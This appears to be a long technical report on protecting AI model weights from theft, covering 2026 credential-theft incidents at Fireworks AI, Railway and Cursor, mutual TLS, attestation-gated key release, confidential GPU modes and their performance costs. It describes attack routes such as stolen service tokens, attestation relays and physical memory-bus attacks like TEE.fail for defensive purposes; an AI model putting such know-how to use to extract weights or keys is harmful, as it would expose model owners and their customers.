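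Premise 3 fails when an intruder takes over an insider. This happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for other businesses. Intruders compromised an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then used that access to reach the company's development systems.

The argument is strongest for a cluster that runs only a single training job for one team and takes no user requests, because anyone who controls one machine there may already have the weights. It is weak for a public service, where the machines that process outsiders' prompts also host the update endpoints.

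#### The cost of checking

The performance objection has some merit for encryption, because the work grows with the amount of data. If one processor core encrypts 5 GB per second, encrypting 1 TB takes 200 core-seconds. To do this within fabric-lib's update time of about 1.2 seconds, the trainers would need around 170 cores, or about five on each of 32 machines with eight GPUs. The inference machines would need the same number to decrypt one copy. The data would also have to pass through main memory, losing the benefit of direct transfer between GPUs. Network cards that encrypt traffic themselves can avoid much of this, if the operator has them.

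Authorising the members of a group takes almost no time by comparison. If checking a certificate takes 10 milliseconds, checking all 17 members one after another takes 0.17 seconds, and this happens only once per training run. Performance is therefore a poor reason to let unknown processes join, even in a system that transfers weights too fast for software encryption to keep up.

### Mutual TLS and workload identity

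With ordinary TLS, the encryption that protects websites, only the server has to present a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too, and each side proves it has the matching private key. For operators who must meet US government rules on cryptography, vLLM's guide suggests adding mutual TLS through a sidecar, a separate process that handles a program's network connections. It also suggests IPsec.

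A sidecar can protect the HTTP calls and TCPStore, which use ordinary network connections. RDMA transfers bypass both the operating system and the sidecar, so they need IPsec or encryption in the network card. If RDMA traffic is unencrypted, an eavesdropper could read the weights in transit, but mutual TLS on the control calls is still worthwhile because it keeps a stranger from starting an update.

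The proxy needs its own rules for what each component may do, because a certificate that identifies worker 7 does not define worker 7's permissions. For example, one rule could allow only the trainer to call `/update_weights`.

Certificates and keys also have to get to the programs that use them. With workload identity, the platform that starts a program confirms its identity. Kubernetes, a common system for running programs on a cluster, can give each program a signed token that names its service account, an account for software. The program sends this token to the storage service. If the service trusts the cluster and has a rule for that account, it returns a temporary credential, so nobody has to put a permanent storage key in a configuration file.

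The rule for who may take part in a transfer has to be narrow. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes an intrusion at a company whose cloud trusted jobs from its automated build system. An intruder with stolen credentials for the company's code repositories created new branches, and the cloud accepted the build jobs that ran from them. Those jobs copied out secrets. The cloud apparently identified the build system correctly, but its rule didn't require the jobs to come from an approved branch. Restricting the rule to protected branches, where changes need a second person's consent, would fix this.

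The same intruder also stole an application's service-account token, which had permission to create programs with full access to the machine they ran on. McCarthy and Ramati trace how that permission led to other accounts' tokens and finally to control of the cluster. An ordinary application doesn't need that permission, and the stolen token would have been much less useful without it.

### Short-lived storage credentials

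A temporary credential limits how long a thief can use it. The loader needs access to the model store only while it fetches the files, which takes 320 seconds for 1 TB at 25 Gbit/s. A permanent key gives it access for far longer than it needs.

A short lifetime doesn't help if a thief gets the credential as soon as the storage service issues it. In 15 minutes at that speed, the thief could download 2.8 TB, more than the full eight-bit version of Qwen3.8. The credential should also allow only reading, cover only one model's files, and work only from the serving network. A thief outside that network then couldn't use it, although an intruder inside the loader still could.

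A loader shouldn't be able to renew its credential at any time, because an intruder who controls the loader could then renew it too, and the credential's short lifetime would make no difference. An operator could have the scheduler issue the credential when it starts a worker, and require a new access decision for any later download.

### IMEX channels

Machines can share GPU memory over NVLink, and mutual TLS and storage credentials do not control access to it. NVIDIA's IMEX service, which runs on each machine, coordinates this sharing. Its channels restrict access by user. They appear on Linux as device files, and the administrator decides which users may open them.

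If the administrator gives every user the same channel, a user again needs only a handle to reach another user's memory. A service that runs jobs for several customers should also remove each customer's access to its channel when that customer's job ends.

### The credential thefts of October and November 2026

In autumn 2026, a series of intrusions tested many of these controls. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, count nine companies that disclosed incidents in October, among them Fireworks AI and the application host Railway. By 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati had counted twenty more. All three work for Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks, but the count relies on the companies' own disclosures.

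The intruders mainly wanted environment variables, the settings in which these platforms store customers' passwords and keys. They especially wanted keys for commercial AI models, which they could use at the owner's expense or resell. Read and McCarthy found no single vulnerability that connects the incidents.

They did track two stolen keys for Amazon's Bedrock service. Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. Over the following days, a program made 14 to 120 calls a day with each key, apparently to confirm that it still worked. Heavy use of one key began four days after the test, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, roughly 90% of them successful. Heavy use of the other began after seven days, with about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, according to Infobae. Wiz estimates that use of the two keys came to more than $100,000 at list prices.

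A credential that expired after an hour might still have passed the first test, but it would have been useless four days later. These keys gave access to the models' answers, not their weights, so the keys' owners could stop the losses by revoking them.

#### Railway

The breach at Railway began on 20 October with a flaw that let the intruder read files on a build machine, including a credential. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that this credential was only for tasks such as uploading container images (packaged programs). An internal workflow system nevertheless authenticated it as coming from a trusted client, without checking what it was for, and exposed a copy of Railway's source code. The workflow system would have stopped the intruder at that point if it had rejected any credential that Railway had not issued for it.

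TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* describes how the source code led the intruder to a misconfigured identity rule that supplied temporary cloud credentials. Their short lifetime did not stop the intruder, who needed them only long enough to reach the next machine and whom Railway did not remove until 21 October. That machine held a credential for decrypting customers' variables. Railway says the breach affected no more than about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total.

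#### Fireworks AI

Fireworks detected its first breach on 6 October. Its initial bulletin, which Infobae summarised on 7 November, said that someone had used internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. When it issued the bulletin, the company had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

Fireworks updated its account of the breaches on 9 November. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the update covered both the first breach and the one through the cloud provider on 23 and 24 October, and that the intruders had reached secrets, billing records and datasets. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, they also reached a few customers' unfinished model weights. It is unclear which breach exposed the weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed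 startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, links them to the first, while Greig mentions the datasets when describing the second.

The update still reports no evidence that prompts, answers or other inference traffic leaked. 杨 notes that Fireworks' inference service doesn't retain this data by default, which leaves less for an intruder to find in storage. The company also doesn't store credit card numbers, so the intruders can't have taken those from it. But the investigation was still going on, and the earlier statement about models was superseded after only about a month.

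Unfinished weights can still be useful, because a model runs once training has produced a complete set of weights, although perhaps not as well as the final version. Fireworks has not disclosed how far along these models were.

One of the stolen secrets was a key that Cursor, a code editor company, had issued to Fireworks for a shared storage bucket. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the key was read-only, so the intruder couldn't alter the files. But the bucket held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, and some of these contained other credentials, which opened more of Cursor's systems. Making the key read-only was right, but it should also have had an expiry date and given access to fewer files.

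To end that access, Cursor had to deactivate the key to its bucket, which it did. Fireworks could not end it by deleting its own copy of the key. According to Fireworks' advice, reported by Infobae, deleting a key stored on a platform doesn't invalidate it, and the customer has to revoke it with the provider that issued it.

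## Releasing decryption keys only to verified receivers

A stolen storage credential is much less useful if it gives access only to encrypted weight files. The model owner can encrypt the weights once, then send them over any network and store them in ordinary cloud storage or on a customer's disk. The owner then has to control a decryption key, typically 32 bytes long, instead of a terabyte of weights.

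Encrypting large files usually involves two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key encrypts the data key and stays in a key management system (KMS). The encrypted data key can travel with the file, and a worker that needs the model sends that key to the KMS for decryption. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, reading the weights then requires permission under the KMS's policy instead of knowledge of a key. The owner should still limit downloads of the encrypted file, because a thief can keep it until a key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

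In the designs below, the receiver is a program inside a trusted execution environment. The KMS requires attestation before it releases the key. Attestation is hardware-signed evidence of which hardware and software are running. The designs don't rely on a password or token because the machine's operator could read it and use it to get the key.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* covers a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host can't read. The model provider first builds and signs the machine's image, encrypts the model, and puts the key and a release policy into a KMS. The platform operator prepares the firmware, the host and the GPUs, and starts the machine. The release then goes as follows:

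1. A verifier sends the machine a nonce, a fresh random number for this request only.
2. A client program inside the machine collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and the software, and binds it to the nonce.
3. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which include the approved firmware and the approved measurements. A measurement is a hash of a piece of software.
4. A key broker, which is part of the KMS, confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result.
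5. The broker sends the model key into the machine over a secure channel.
6. The inference program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to accept requests.

The nonce prevents an attacker from recording an honest machine's evidence and replaying it later. It doesn't prevent a relay, in which the attacker forwards the fresh nonce to an honest machine and presents that machine's evidence as its own. To prevent this, the receiver in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in the evidence, so that the hardware signs the key together with the measurements. The KMS then encrypts the data key with that public key. The attacker can forward the encrypted data key but can't decrypt it, because the private key never left the honest machine.

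The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, revoked certificates, an unapproved GPU state and disabled security features. It checks for disabled security features because an operator could inspect a program that runs in debug mode. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also requires the system to withhold the key whenever a check fails, and to log every release without recording keys, weights or prompts. If a broker released keys while the verifier was offline, an attacker would have a reason to take it offline.

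NVIDIA's Kubernetes page, also titled *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, adds the container image, its runtime policy and its identity to the evidence. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* notes that changing such components can change whether the key is released. A security patch can therefore prevent a worker from getting the key until someone approves the new measurement.

### What attestation proves

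Valid evidence shows that a genuine chip signed it after the verifier sent the nonce, and that the measured software had the approved hashes. If the evidence includes a temporary public key, it also shows that this key belongs to the attested environment. These conclusions assume that the hardware measures software correctly and that nobody has extracted its signing key.

Attestation doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws. A web server with a bug in its input handling has the same hash whether or not someone is exploiting the bug. Attestation also doesn't rule out harmful behaviour that the reviewers missed or accepted. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by Imran Siddique of the company OPAQUE, gives the example of an application that still has its approved data-export function after attestation.

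The evidence can also be out of date even when a fresh nonce shows that the response is new, because the measurements in it may describe the machine as it was last week. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design in which a security chip measures each stage of the boot process. If an intruder takes over a program after boot without changing any measured file, those measurements stay the same.

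A hash is also of little use to someone who doesn't know which source code the program was compiled from. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same code and checks that it gets an identical file, so that the parties can confirm that the program matches the source they audited. Without one, the party that builds the program could add something that isn't in the audited source.

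### Who the parties still have to trust

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the architecture keeps people with privileged access to the host, storage or network from seeing the weights by normal administrative means. It still relies on several parties for other things:

| Party | What NVIDIA's design trusts it to do | What it could do if it broke that trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved software | Supply an image that leaks users' data |
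| Platform operator | Launch the machines correctly and keep them running | Shut them down or block the network |
| Provider of the confidential-computing software | Implement measurement and attestation correctly | Let unapproved software pass the checks |
| Application developer | Follow the data owner's rules on access and logging | Record prompts and answers |
| Key-release authority | Maintain the reference values and apply the policy | Release the key to an unapproved program |

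NVIDIA also excludes vulnerable inference code, side channels and physical attacks from the design's threat model. Excluding vulnerable inference code matters a lot for a serving system, because that code continually processes input from untrusted users.

NVIDIA is less strict about source code than Pattern Labs and Anthropic. It says the parties can agree on signed files, measurements, network paths and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code, though high-assurance deployments may still need a source review or reproducible builds. This is reasonable for the model provider, which wrote the image and wants to protect its own weights. The data owner takes more risk, since NVIDIA lists a malicious image from the model provider among the unprotected cases.

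#### Where the key service runs

For the weights, the most sensitive role is the key-release authority. Anyone who can edit the release policy can add a rule in their own favour and then decrypt the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS:

- A cloud provider's KMS, in the model owner's account, is the most convenient and may already support attestation. However, an intruder with the owner's administrator account could change the policy, and the cloud provider itself technically has access.
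- A KMS on the model owner's own machine is out of the cloud provider's reach. The owner then has to secure the connection, protect the keys and write the code that checks attestation, where a mistake could let a false receiver through.
- A KMS inside the trusted execution environment can generate the key there and never let it out. This is hard to build if the environment has no permanent storage, because the key disappears when the machine stops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the two highest security levels of RAND, a US research organisation, as effectively requiring this option.

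NVIDIA's virtual-machine guide places the keys in an "on-prem" KMS, on some organisation's own premises. If the customer controls that KMS and only software enforces its policy, Pattern Labs and Anthropic would consider the model owner's assurance broken, because the customer could bypass the policy. An independent key-release authority would be better, but the model owner would have to trust it.

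One suggestion for especially risky models is to keep the key management service offline until a worker needs to load the weights. An intruder with stolen access to the service would then have far fewer opportunities to request a key.

### The model loader and invoker

An inference server contains a lot of code that changes often, such as the parts that schedule requests and manage memory. If all of this code could access the decrypted weights, the parties would have to review and approve it all after every change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose putting only a small program, the "model loader and invoker", in the trusted environment. This program decrypts weights and prompts, runs the model and returns the output.

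Anthropic says it is developing a version of this idea in which the loader runs in its own virtual machine and appears to the rest of the inference server as an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip). The server sends the loader encrypted data and a request to run a program on the real accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, and signing requires review by several engineers. The loader encrypts the results before returning them.

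The loader doesn't need to trust the rest of the server, which never has the decryption key or the unencrypted weights. A compromised scheduler could drop or reorder requests, but it couldn't read the weights. A flaw like the one in Triton, confined to this outer part, would expose the weights only in encrypted form.

With this arrangement, the model owner must also trust the build server. If an intruder got a harmful program signed there, the loader would run it alongside the unencrypted weights. This is still an improvement, because one build server with mandatory review is easier to guard than every component of the inference server.

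The loader must not contain secrets, because anyone with its image could extract them. It is also independent of model architecture, so one loader can serve many models and its measurement rarely has to change. But this means the measurement doesn't identify the model. If the owner encrypts two versions with the same key, an attested loader could decrypt the older one instead of the intended newer one, so the release policy should specify the weights as well as the software.

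Anthropic presented this in June 2025 as early research. The features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not well established then, so Anthropic relied on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. Under those conditions, a loader protects the weights from the rest of the inference server, but only partly from the compute provider.

### Revocation after the key is out

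Once a receiver has the key, the broker can only refuse later requests. Refusal stops a worker from loading the model after a restart, but it doesn't affect a running process that has already decrypted the weights or an unencrypted copy stored elsewhere.

Suppose the receiver holds the key on a one-hour lease and must then ask the broker to renew it. The model is 1 TB, and an intruder takes over the inference program inside the trusted environment after ten minutes:

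| Minute | Key broker | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checks the evidence and releases the key | Starts loading the weights |
| 9 | Does nothing | Finishes loading and starts answering requests |
| 10 | Has no sign of a problem | Comes under the intruder's control |
| 16 | Has no sign of a problem | Has sent out a full copy, at 25 Gbit/s |
| 30 | Learns of the intrusion and blocks renewal | Continues to run |
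| 60 | Refuses to renew the lease | Should stop, but the intruder can skip this step |

The lease provides almost no protection here, because the intruder has a full copy 44 minutes before it ends. Even if a separate machine limited outgoing traffic to 1 Gbit/s, the intruder could send 375 GB before the lease ended. If nobody had noticed the intrusion by minute 60, the broker would renew the lease, because the measurements of the approved software would be unchanged.

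An intruder might not need to send out the weights. If the data key is still in memory and the encrypted file is available elsewhere, sending out the 32-byte key is enough, and no practical limit on traffic would prevent that. The loader should therefore erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights.

A lease works much better when the program is intact but its surroundings are hostile. Suppose a customer runs a licensed model on its own machines and the licence ends. The customer can't read the protected memory, and can't alter the program without changing its measurement. When the lease ends, the unmodified program stops serving and erases the weights without needing the customer's cooperation. To do this on time, the program needs a clock that the customer can't set back.

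Shorter leases make revocation take effect sooner. If the owner revokes permission at a random moment, an intact worker with a one-hour lease continues for 30 minutes on average, and one with a five-minute lease continues for two and a half minutes. But a worker also stops if the broker is down for longer than the time left on its lease. With five-minute leases, a ten-minute outage would stop every worker, and any worker that had erased the weights would then need several minutes to reload a large model.

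The owner has to stop the compromised worker's virtual machine from outside as well as block its renewal. The platform operator can stop the machine in an emergency, unless the operator is the adversary.

### Re-attestation, rotation and separate keys

| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-attestation | Renewal by workers whose software, firmware or certificates no longer qualify | An intruder who hasn't changed the measurements |
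| Key rotation | Use of an old key on newly encrypted weights | Old files, and weights already decrypted |
| A separate key per shard | How much of the model one receiver can decrypt | The shard that the receiver needs |

Periodic re-attestation is useful when approval changes. If engineers find a flaw in an approved loader, they should remove its measurement from the policy at once. Otherwise an attacker could start the flawed version, which would still qualify for the key, and exploit it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this risk as devastating. Removing the measurement blocks new key releases to that loader immediately, but copies that are already running stop only at their next renewal.

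Either of the two keys can be rotated. Replacing the KMS's key and re-encrypting the data key takes very little work, but a thief who has the data key can still decrypt the stored weights. To prevent this, the owner has to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key, though a thief who saved the old file can still decrypt it with the old key. Rotation is most useful when the weights themselves change, for example if a trainer encrypts each new version with a new key, because the old key can't decrypt the new version.

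Pattern Labs and Anthropic give two further reasons to avoid reusing a key: a leaked key exposes everything encrypted with it, and a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data with one key. In AES-GCM, a common cipher that also detects tampering, a single message can hold at most about 69 GB, so a 1 TB model must be split into at least 15 messages.

The owner could also encrypt each shard, or part of the model, with its own key. If a 1 TB model were split into 16 equal shards on 16 separately protected machines, each machine would receive one key and could decrypt only 62.5 GB. An intruder would have to compromise all 16 machines to get the complete model this way. Separate keys help little if one virtual machine contains all the GPUs, because that machine needs every key. They also stop helping if the trainer later broadcasts the full weights to every worker.

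The broker needs a record of which machine should have which shard. All 16 machines probably run the same approved image, so their software measurements are the same. A broker that checked only the measurements would let one machine collect all 16 keys.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Model owners and customers also need a common way to state the conditions for releasing a key. In September 2026, OPAQUE, which runs AI workloads in trusted execution environments, published a proposed format, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the release consists of a developer preview of the specification, a Python toolkit and 91 public tests.

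A manifest identifies a set of weights and contains the policy for unlocking them, including the approved measurements of the serving software and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and the custodian, who operates the key-release service, both sign the manifest. The manifest can also link to OpenSSF Model Signing, a separate scheme for signing model files, to connect the weights to a record of where they came from.

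The broker must have its own record of which manifest it accepts. The Agentic AI Foundation article points out that valid signatures alone don't give authority to a policy supplied by the requester. An attacker could write a permissive manifest and sign it with their own keys.

WCM's release procedure resembles NVIDIA's, with a single-use challenge, the temporary public key that protects against relays, and evidence from the GPU where the policy requires it. The specification then requires the worker to renew its authorisation at a set interval. If the authorisation lapses, the worker must stop serving and wipe its key. This leaves the decrypted weights in GPU memory, so a deployment should erase those too.

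Siddique ran the public example with version 0.28.2 of the toolkit. The example released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused one for a modified serving stack, because the new measurement wasn't on the accepted list. It uses made-up attestation evidence, loads no weights and uses no protected hardware, so it tests the policy logic but not memory confidentiality or key delivery.

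The 91 tests cover signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models, which could help a model owner keep track of quantised copies. The tests have similar limits. They use made-up root certificates and don't verify the GPU's cryptographic evidence, and Siddique calls them a self-test of the reference software, not an independent certification. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers, but an operator still has to test the hardware it plans to use.

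Siddique also warns that a Python program can change its status to "expired" without erasing anything from memory. Whoever deploys WCM has to connect the expiry to the serving program and to a suitable clock, and confirm that the erasure works.

Help Net Security describes a further limit that better software can't remove. An attacker who physically extracts a chip's signing key can sign false evidence that the broker can't distinguish from real evidence. The broker would then send the model key to an ordinary computer. The broker can reject the chip once someone has discovered the extraction and revoked the chip's certificate, but the attacker keeps any model key already released.

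## Hiding weights from the machine's operator

Once the key broker releases the model key, the receiving machine decrypts the weights. That machine often belongs to someone other than the model owner, and its operator controls the host system and the hypervisor and can attach equipment to the hardware. To keep the weights from the operator, the model owner has to protect them along the whole path from the processor's memory to the last GPU.

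The usual arrangement combines a confidential virtual machine, based on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (including the B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000). NVIDIA has published little about how the mode works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs it from open-source drivers, patents and experiments on an H100.

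| Stretch | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Processor memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe link from processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access-controlled only | Access-controlled, encryption unsettled |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted in multi-GPU confidential mode |
| Network to another machine | Encrypted only if the software does it | Encrypted only if the software does it |

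### Following the weights through the machine

#### From the processor to the GPU

The processor encrypts the virtual machine's private memory with a key it creates for that machine alone. The GPU can't read this memory. To reach the GPU, the weights have to cross the PCIe link, where an operator could install a device that records traffic. In 2021 an attack called Hermes used unencrypted PCIe traffic to reconstruct neural networks with no loss of accuracy.

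In confidential mode, weights cross the link as follows:

1. At startup, the driver in the virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU agree on a secret, from which they derive session keys.
2. Software in the virtual machine encrypts a piece of the weights and puts it in a staging buffer. This is ordinary shared memory, which the GPU and the operator can both read.
3. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the encrypted piece over PCIe.
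4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the piece, decrypts it, and writes it into a protected region of GPU memory.

An H100 has eight logical copy engines. Each engine has four keys, and which one applies depends on the direction of the copy and on whether an application or the operating system is using the engine. Each channel also has a counter, which makes the check fail if someone replays an old message.

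Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this procedure because weights travel through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, but they did observe CUDA requesting the copy engines' keys. Two later studies on Blackwell add clear evidence that transfers on this path are encrypted. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) moved 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the processor and counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) disabled the processor's fast encryption instructions, and two-way transfers slowed from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s.

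#### Inside GPU memory

The GPU needs the weights' actual values to compute with them. According to Gu and colleagues, GPU memory holds the weights as plaintext, and a firewall stops the host from reading them. They tested a related part of this firewall by reading all 16 MB of the window through which the host normally controls the GPU. Of the roughly 4.2 million reads, 7.94% returned a non-zero value with confidential mode off, compared with 0.02% with it on. That still left 1,042 non-zero fields, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of the GPU's control fields do.

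Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether weights are encrypted in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the memory's contents as plaintext behind access controls, whereas Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted there. For Hopper, the first description has much better support because it rests on the H100 analysis. Asad and Grunseid offer no evidence for their claim and did not set out to audit security. Their list of what confidential mode encrypts includes PCIe copies, GPU commands and NVLink traffic, but not GPU memory.

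It is still unclear whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Yin and Wang call the memory "firewalled, not encrypted", but they rely on the H100 analysis for this. In their tests, a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300 took only 0.12% longer in confidential mode, although a separate memory test ran 8.8% slower. These timings fit their description but don't prove it, because dedicated encryption hardware might also add very little delay. A model owner should assume that the memory holds plaintext unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise for the particular GPU.

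This assumption matters most for the RTX Pro 6000, because its GDDR7 memory chips are on the circuit board beside the GPU, where they are easier to probe. The H100 and B300 use high-bandwidth memory inside the GPU's package, and opening the package to probe the memory would probably destroy the chip.

#### Between GPUs

On Hopper, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. The operator keeps other tenants off the NVLink links by assigning an entire group of connected GPUs to one tenant. An operator who can tap the links or their switches could still read the NVLink traffic.

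Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that this reduces copy-engine bandwidth by about 11%, and that a small write to another GPU takes 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300 GPUs in one confidential virtual machine.

Blackwell also lets several tenants share the NVLink switches, with one, two, four or eight GPUs each. A host program called Fabric Manager sets up these partitions. A tenant can verify its GPUs and its virtual machine, but not Fabric Manager or the routes it has programmed. Encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, as long as only the tenant's GPUs have the keys.

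#### To another machine

The GPU's confidential mode doesn't protect traffic between servers, so the serving software has to encrypt it. Asad and Grunseid report that the mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA. Data must therefore go from the GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and from there to the other GPU. This rules out weight updates like those of fabric-lib, in which a trainer writes directly into a remote GPU's memory. It also makes separating prefill from decode harder.

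Asad and Grunseid did not time such a transfer, but they measured about 10 GB/s for encrypted copies to one GPU. At that rate, copying one GPU's 120 GB share of Ling-2.6-1T to the GPU would take 12 seconds, on top of the time for the earlier steps.

A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, would let a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU or network card as a trusted device. The device could then access the machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link, without staging buffers. Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, but Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still use staging buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

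### What the operator can see around the encrypted data

Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and an H100. They reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing them.

| Traffic | What the operator can still see or affect |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Can read the queue's position markers, and might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
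| Small memory transfers through that processor | Can estimate a transfer's size from its timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Can see when a fault occurs |
| Memory shared between processor and GPU address spaces | Can change some queue entries, though signatures may stop altered commands from running |
| Erasure of freed GPU memory | Can read the erase commands and forge the signal that they have finished |
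| CUDA data and programs | Mostly unknown, because the software is closed |

None of the confirmed leaks reveals the values of the weights. The forged completion signal comes closest to putting them at risk, because a driver could pass on memory that the GPU has not yet erased. The GPU verifies a signature on the erase commands, which prevents the operator from altering them. Authenticating the completion signal as well would fix the problem. However, in the versions that Gu and colleagues studied, the engine that erases the memory can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, and it has no key for protecting messages back to the driver.

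The operator may learn more from attacking the virtual machine than from attacking the GPU. The virtual machine contains the weights before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues list about a dozen studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's protections. The manufacturers address these flaws through firmware and microcode updates.

### Physical attacks on processor memory

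Confidential computing is supposed to protect data from someone who controls the host, but its designers exclude some physical attacks. Gu and colleagues, for example, treat probing memory inside the GPU package as out of scope. Researchers have concentrated on the processor's memory, whose modules plug into the motherboard.

BadRAM, published in 2025, made a memory module report the wrong size, which let two addresses lead to the same physical memory and defeated AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory at startup. Later that year, Battering RAM got past startup checks by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its DDR4 memory that behaved normally until the machine had started. Another attack, WireTap, used a similar board to recover an attestation key from Intel's SGX, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

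In October 2025, TEE.fail extended this approach to DDR5, the memory in servers that support TDX. WireTap and TEE.fail work because the processor always encrypts the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory bus can therefore recognise repeated values, and the researchers used these to work out secret keys.

Intel and AMD replied that attacks through physical access to the memory bus are outside their products' threat models, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. This position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but it doesn't help a model owner whose customer runs a licensed model on its own premises, because the customer is the likely adversary and has physical access to the machine.

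The stolen attestation key endangers the weights more than anything else in the attacked machine's memory, because an attacker can use it to get the model key from the broker. TEE.fail showed that false evidence signed with such a key also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection, without any attack on the GPU itself. A broker can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to individual processors whose location the model owner has checked, rather than to any processor with a valid signature.

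### What confidential mode costs

Published figures for the loss of throughput range from nothing to almost 60%. They depend heavily on the workload and the serving software.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares confidential and normal operation on a Google Cloud machine. It reports throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the slower, confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) also tests the H100, along with models running entirely on Intel processors.

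| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language-model inference, various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, TDX | Llama2, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | 5.5–10.7% |
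| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, sustained generation | 13.0% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model | 27.6% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GLM-4.7-Flash, various numbers of requests at once | 23–59% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
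| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | About 3% |

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, confidential mode also increased the average wait for the first token by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger one. The larger model's throughput levelled off at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while in normal mode it kept rising until it reached 1.01 with 40.

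Running a model on the processor alone is more secure than using a GPU because it avoids the GPU link and keeps the weights in encrypted memory. But Chrapek and colleagues found that the performance loss from TDX grew to between 12% and 24% when they used two processors. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama2 needed both processors and ran slower than their target of 200 milliseconds per token.

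#### Why transfers between processor and GPU dominate

The GPU computes almost as fast as before. In tests by Yin and Wang, large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but copies from the processor to the GPU slowed from 55.48 to 11.26 GB/s.

Bandwidth is only part of the problem, because generating a token requires many small exchanges. The processor has to tell the GPU which programs to run, send it a few indices, and collect the chosen token. Each exchange has a fixed cost in confidential mode, however little data it carries. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds every time the processor submits a program to the GPU. In one vLLM test, each step of generation required about 185 submissions:

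185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

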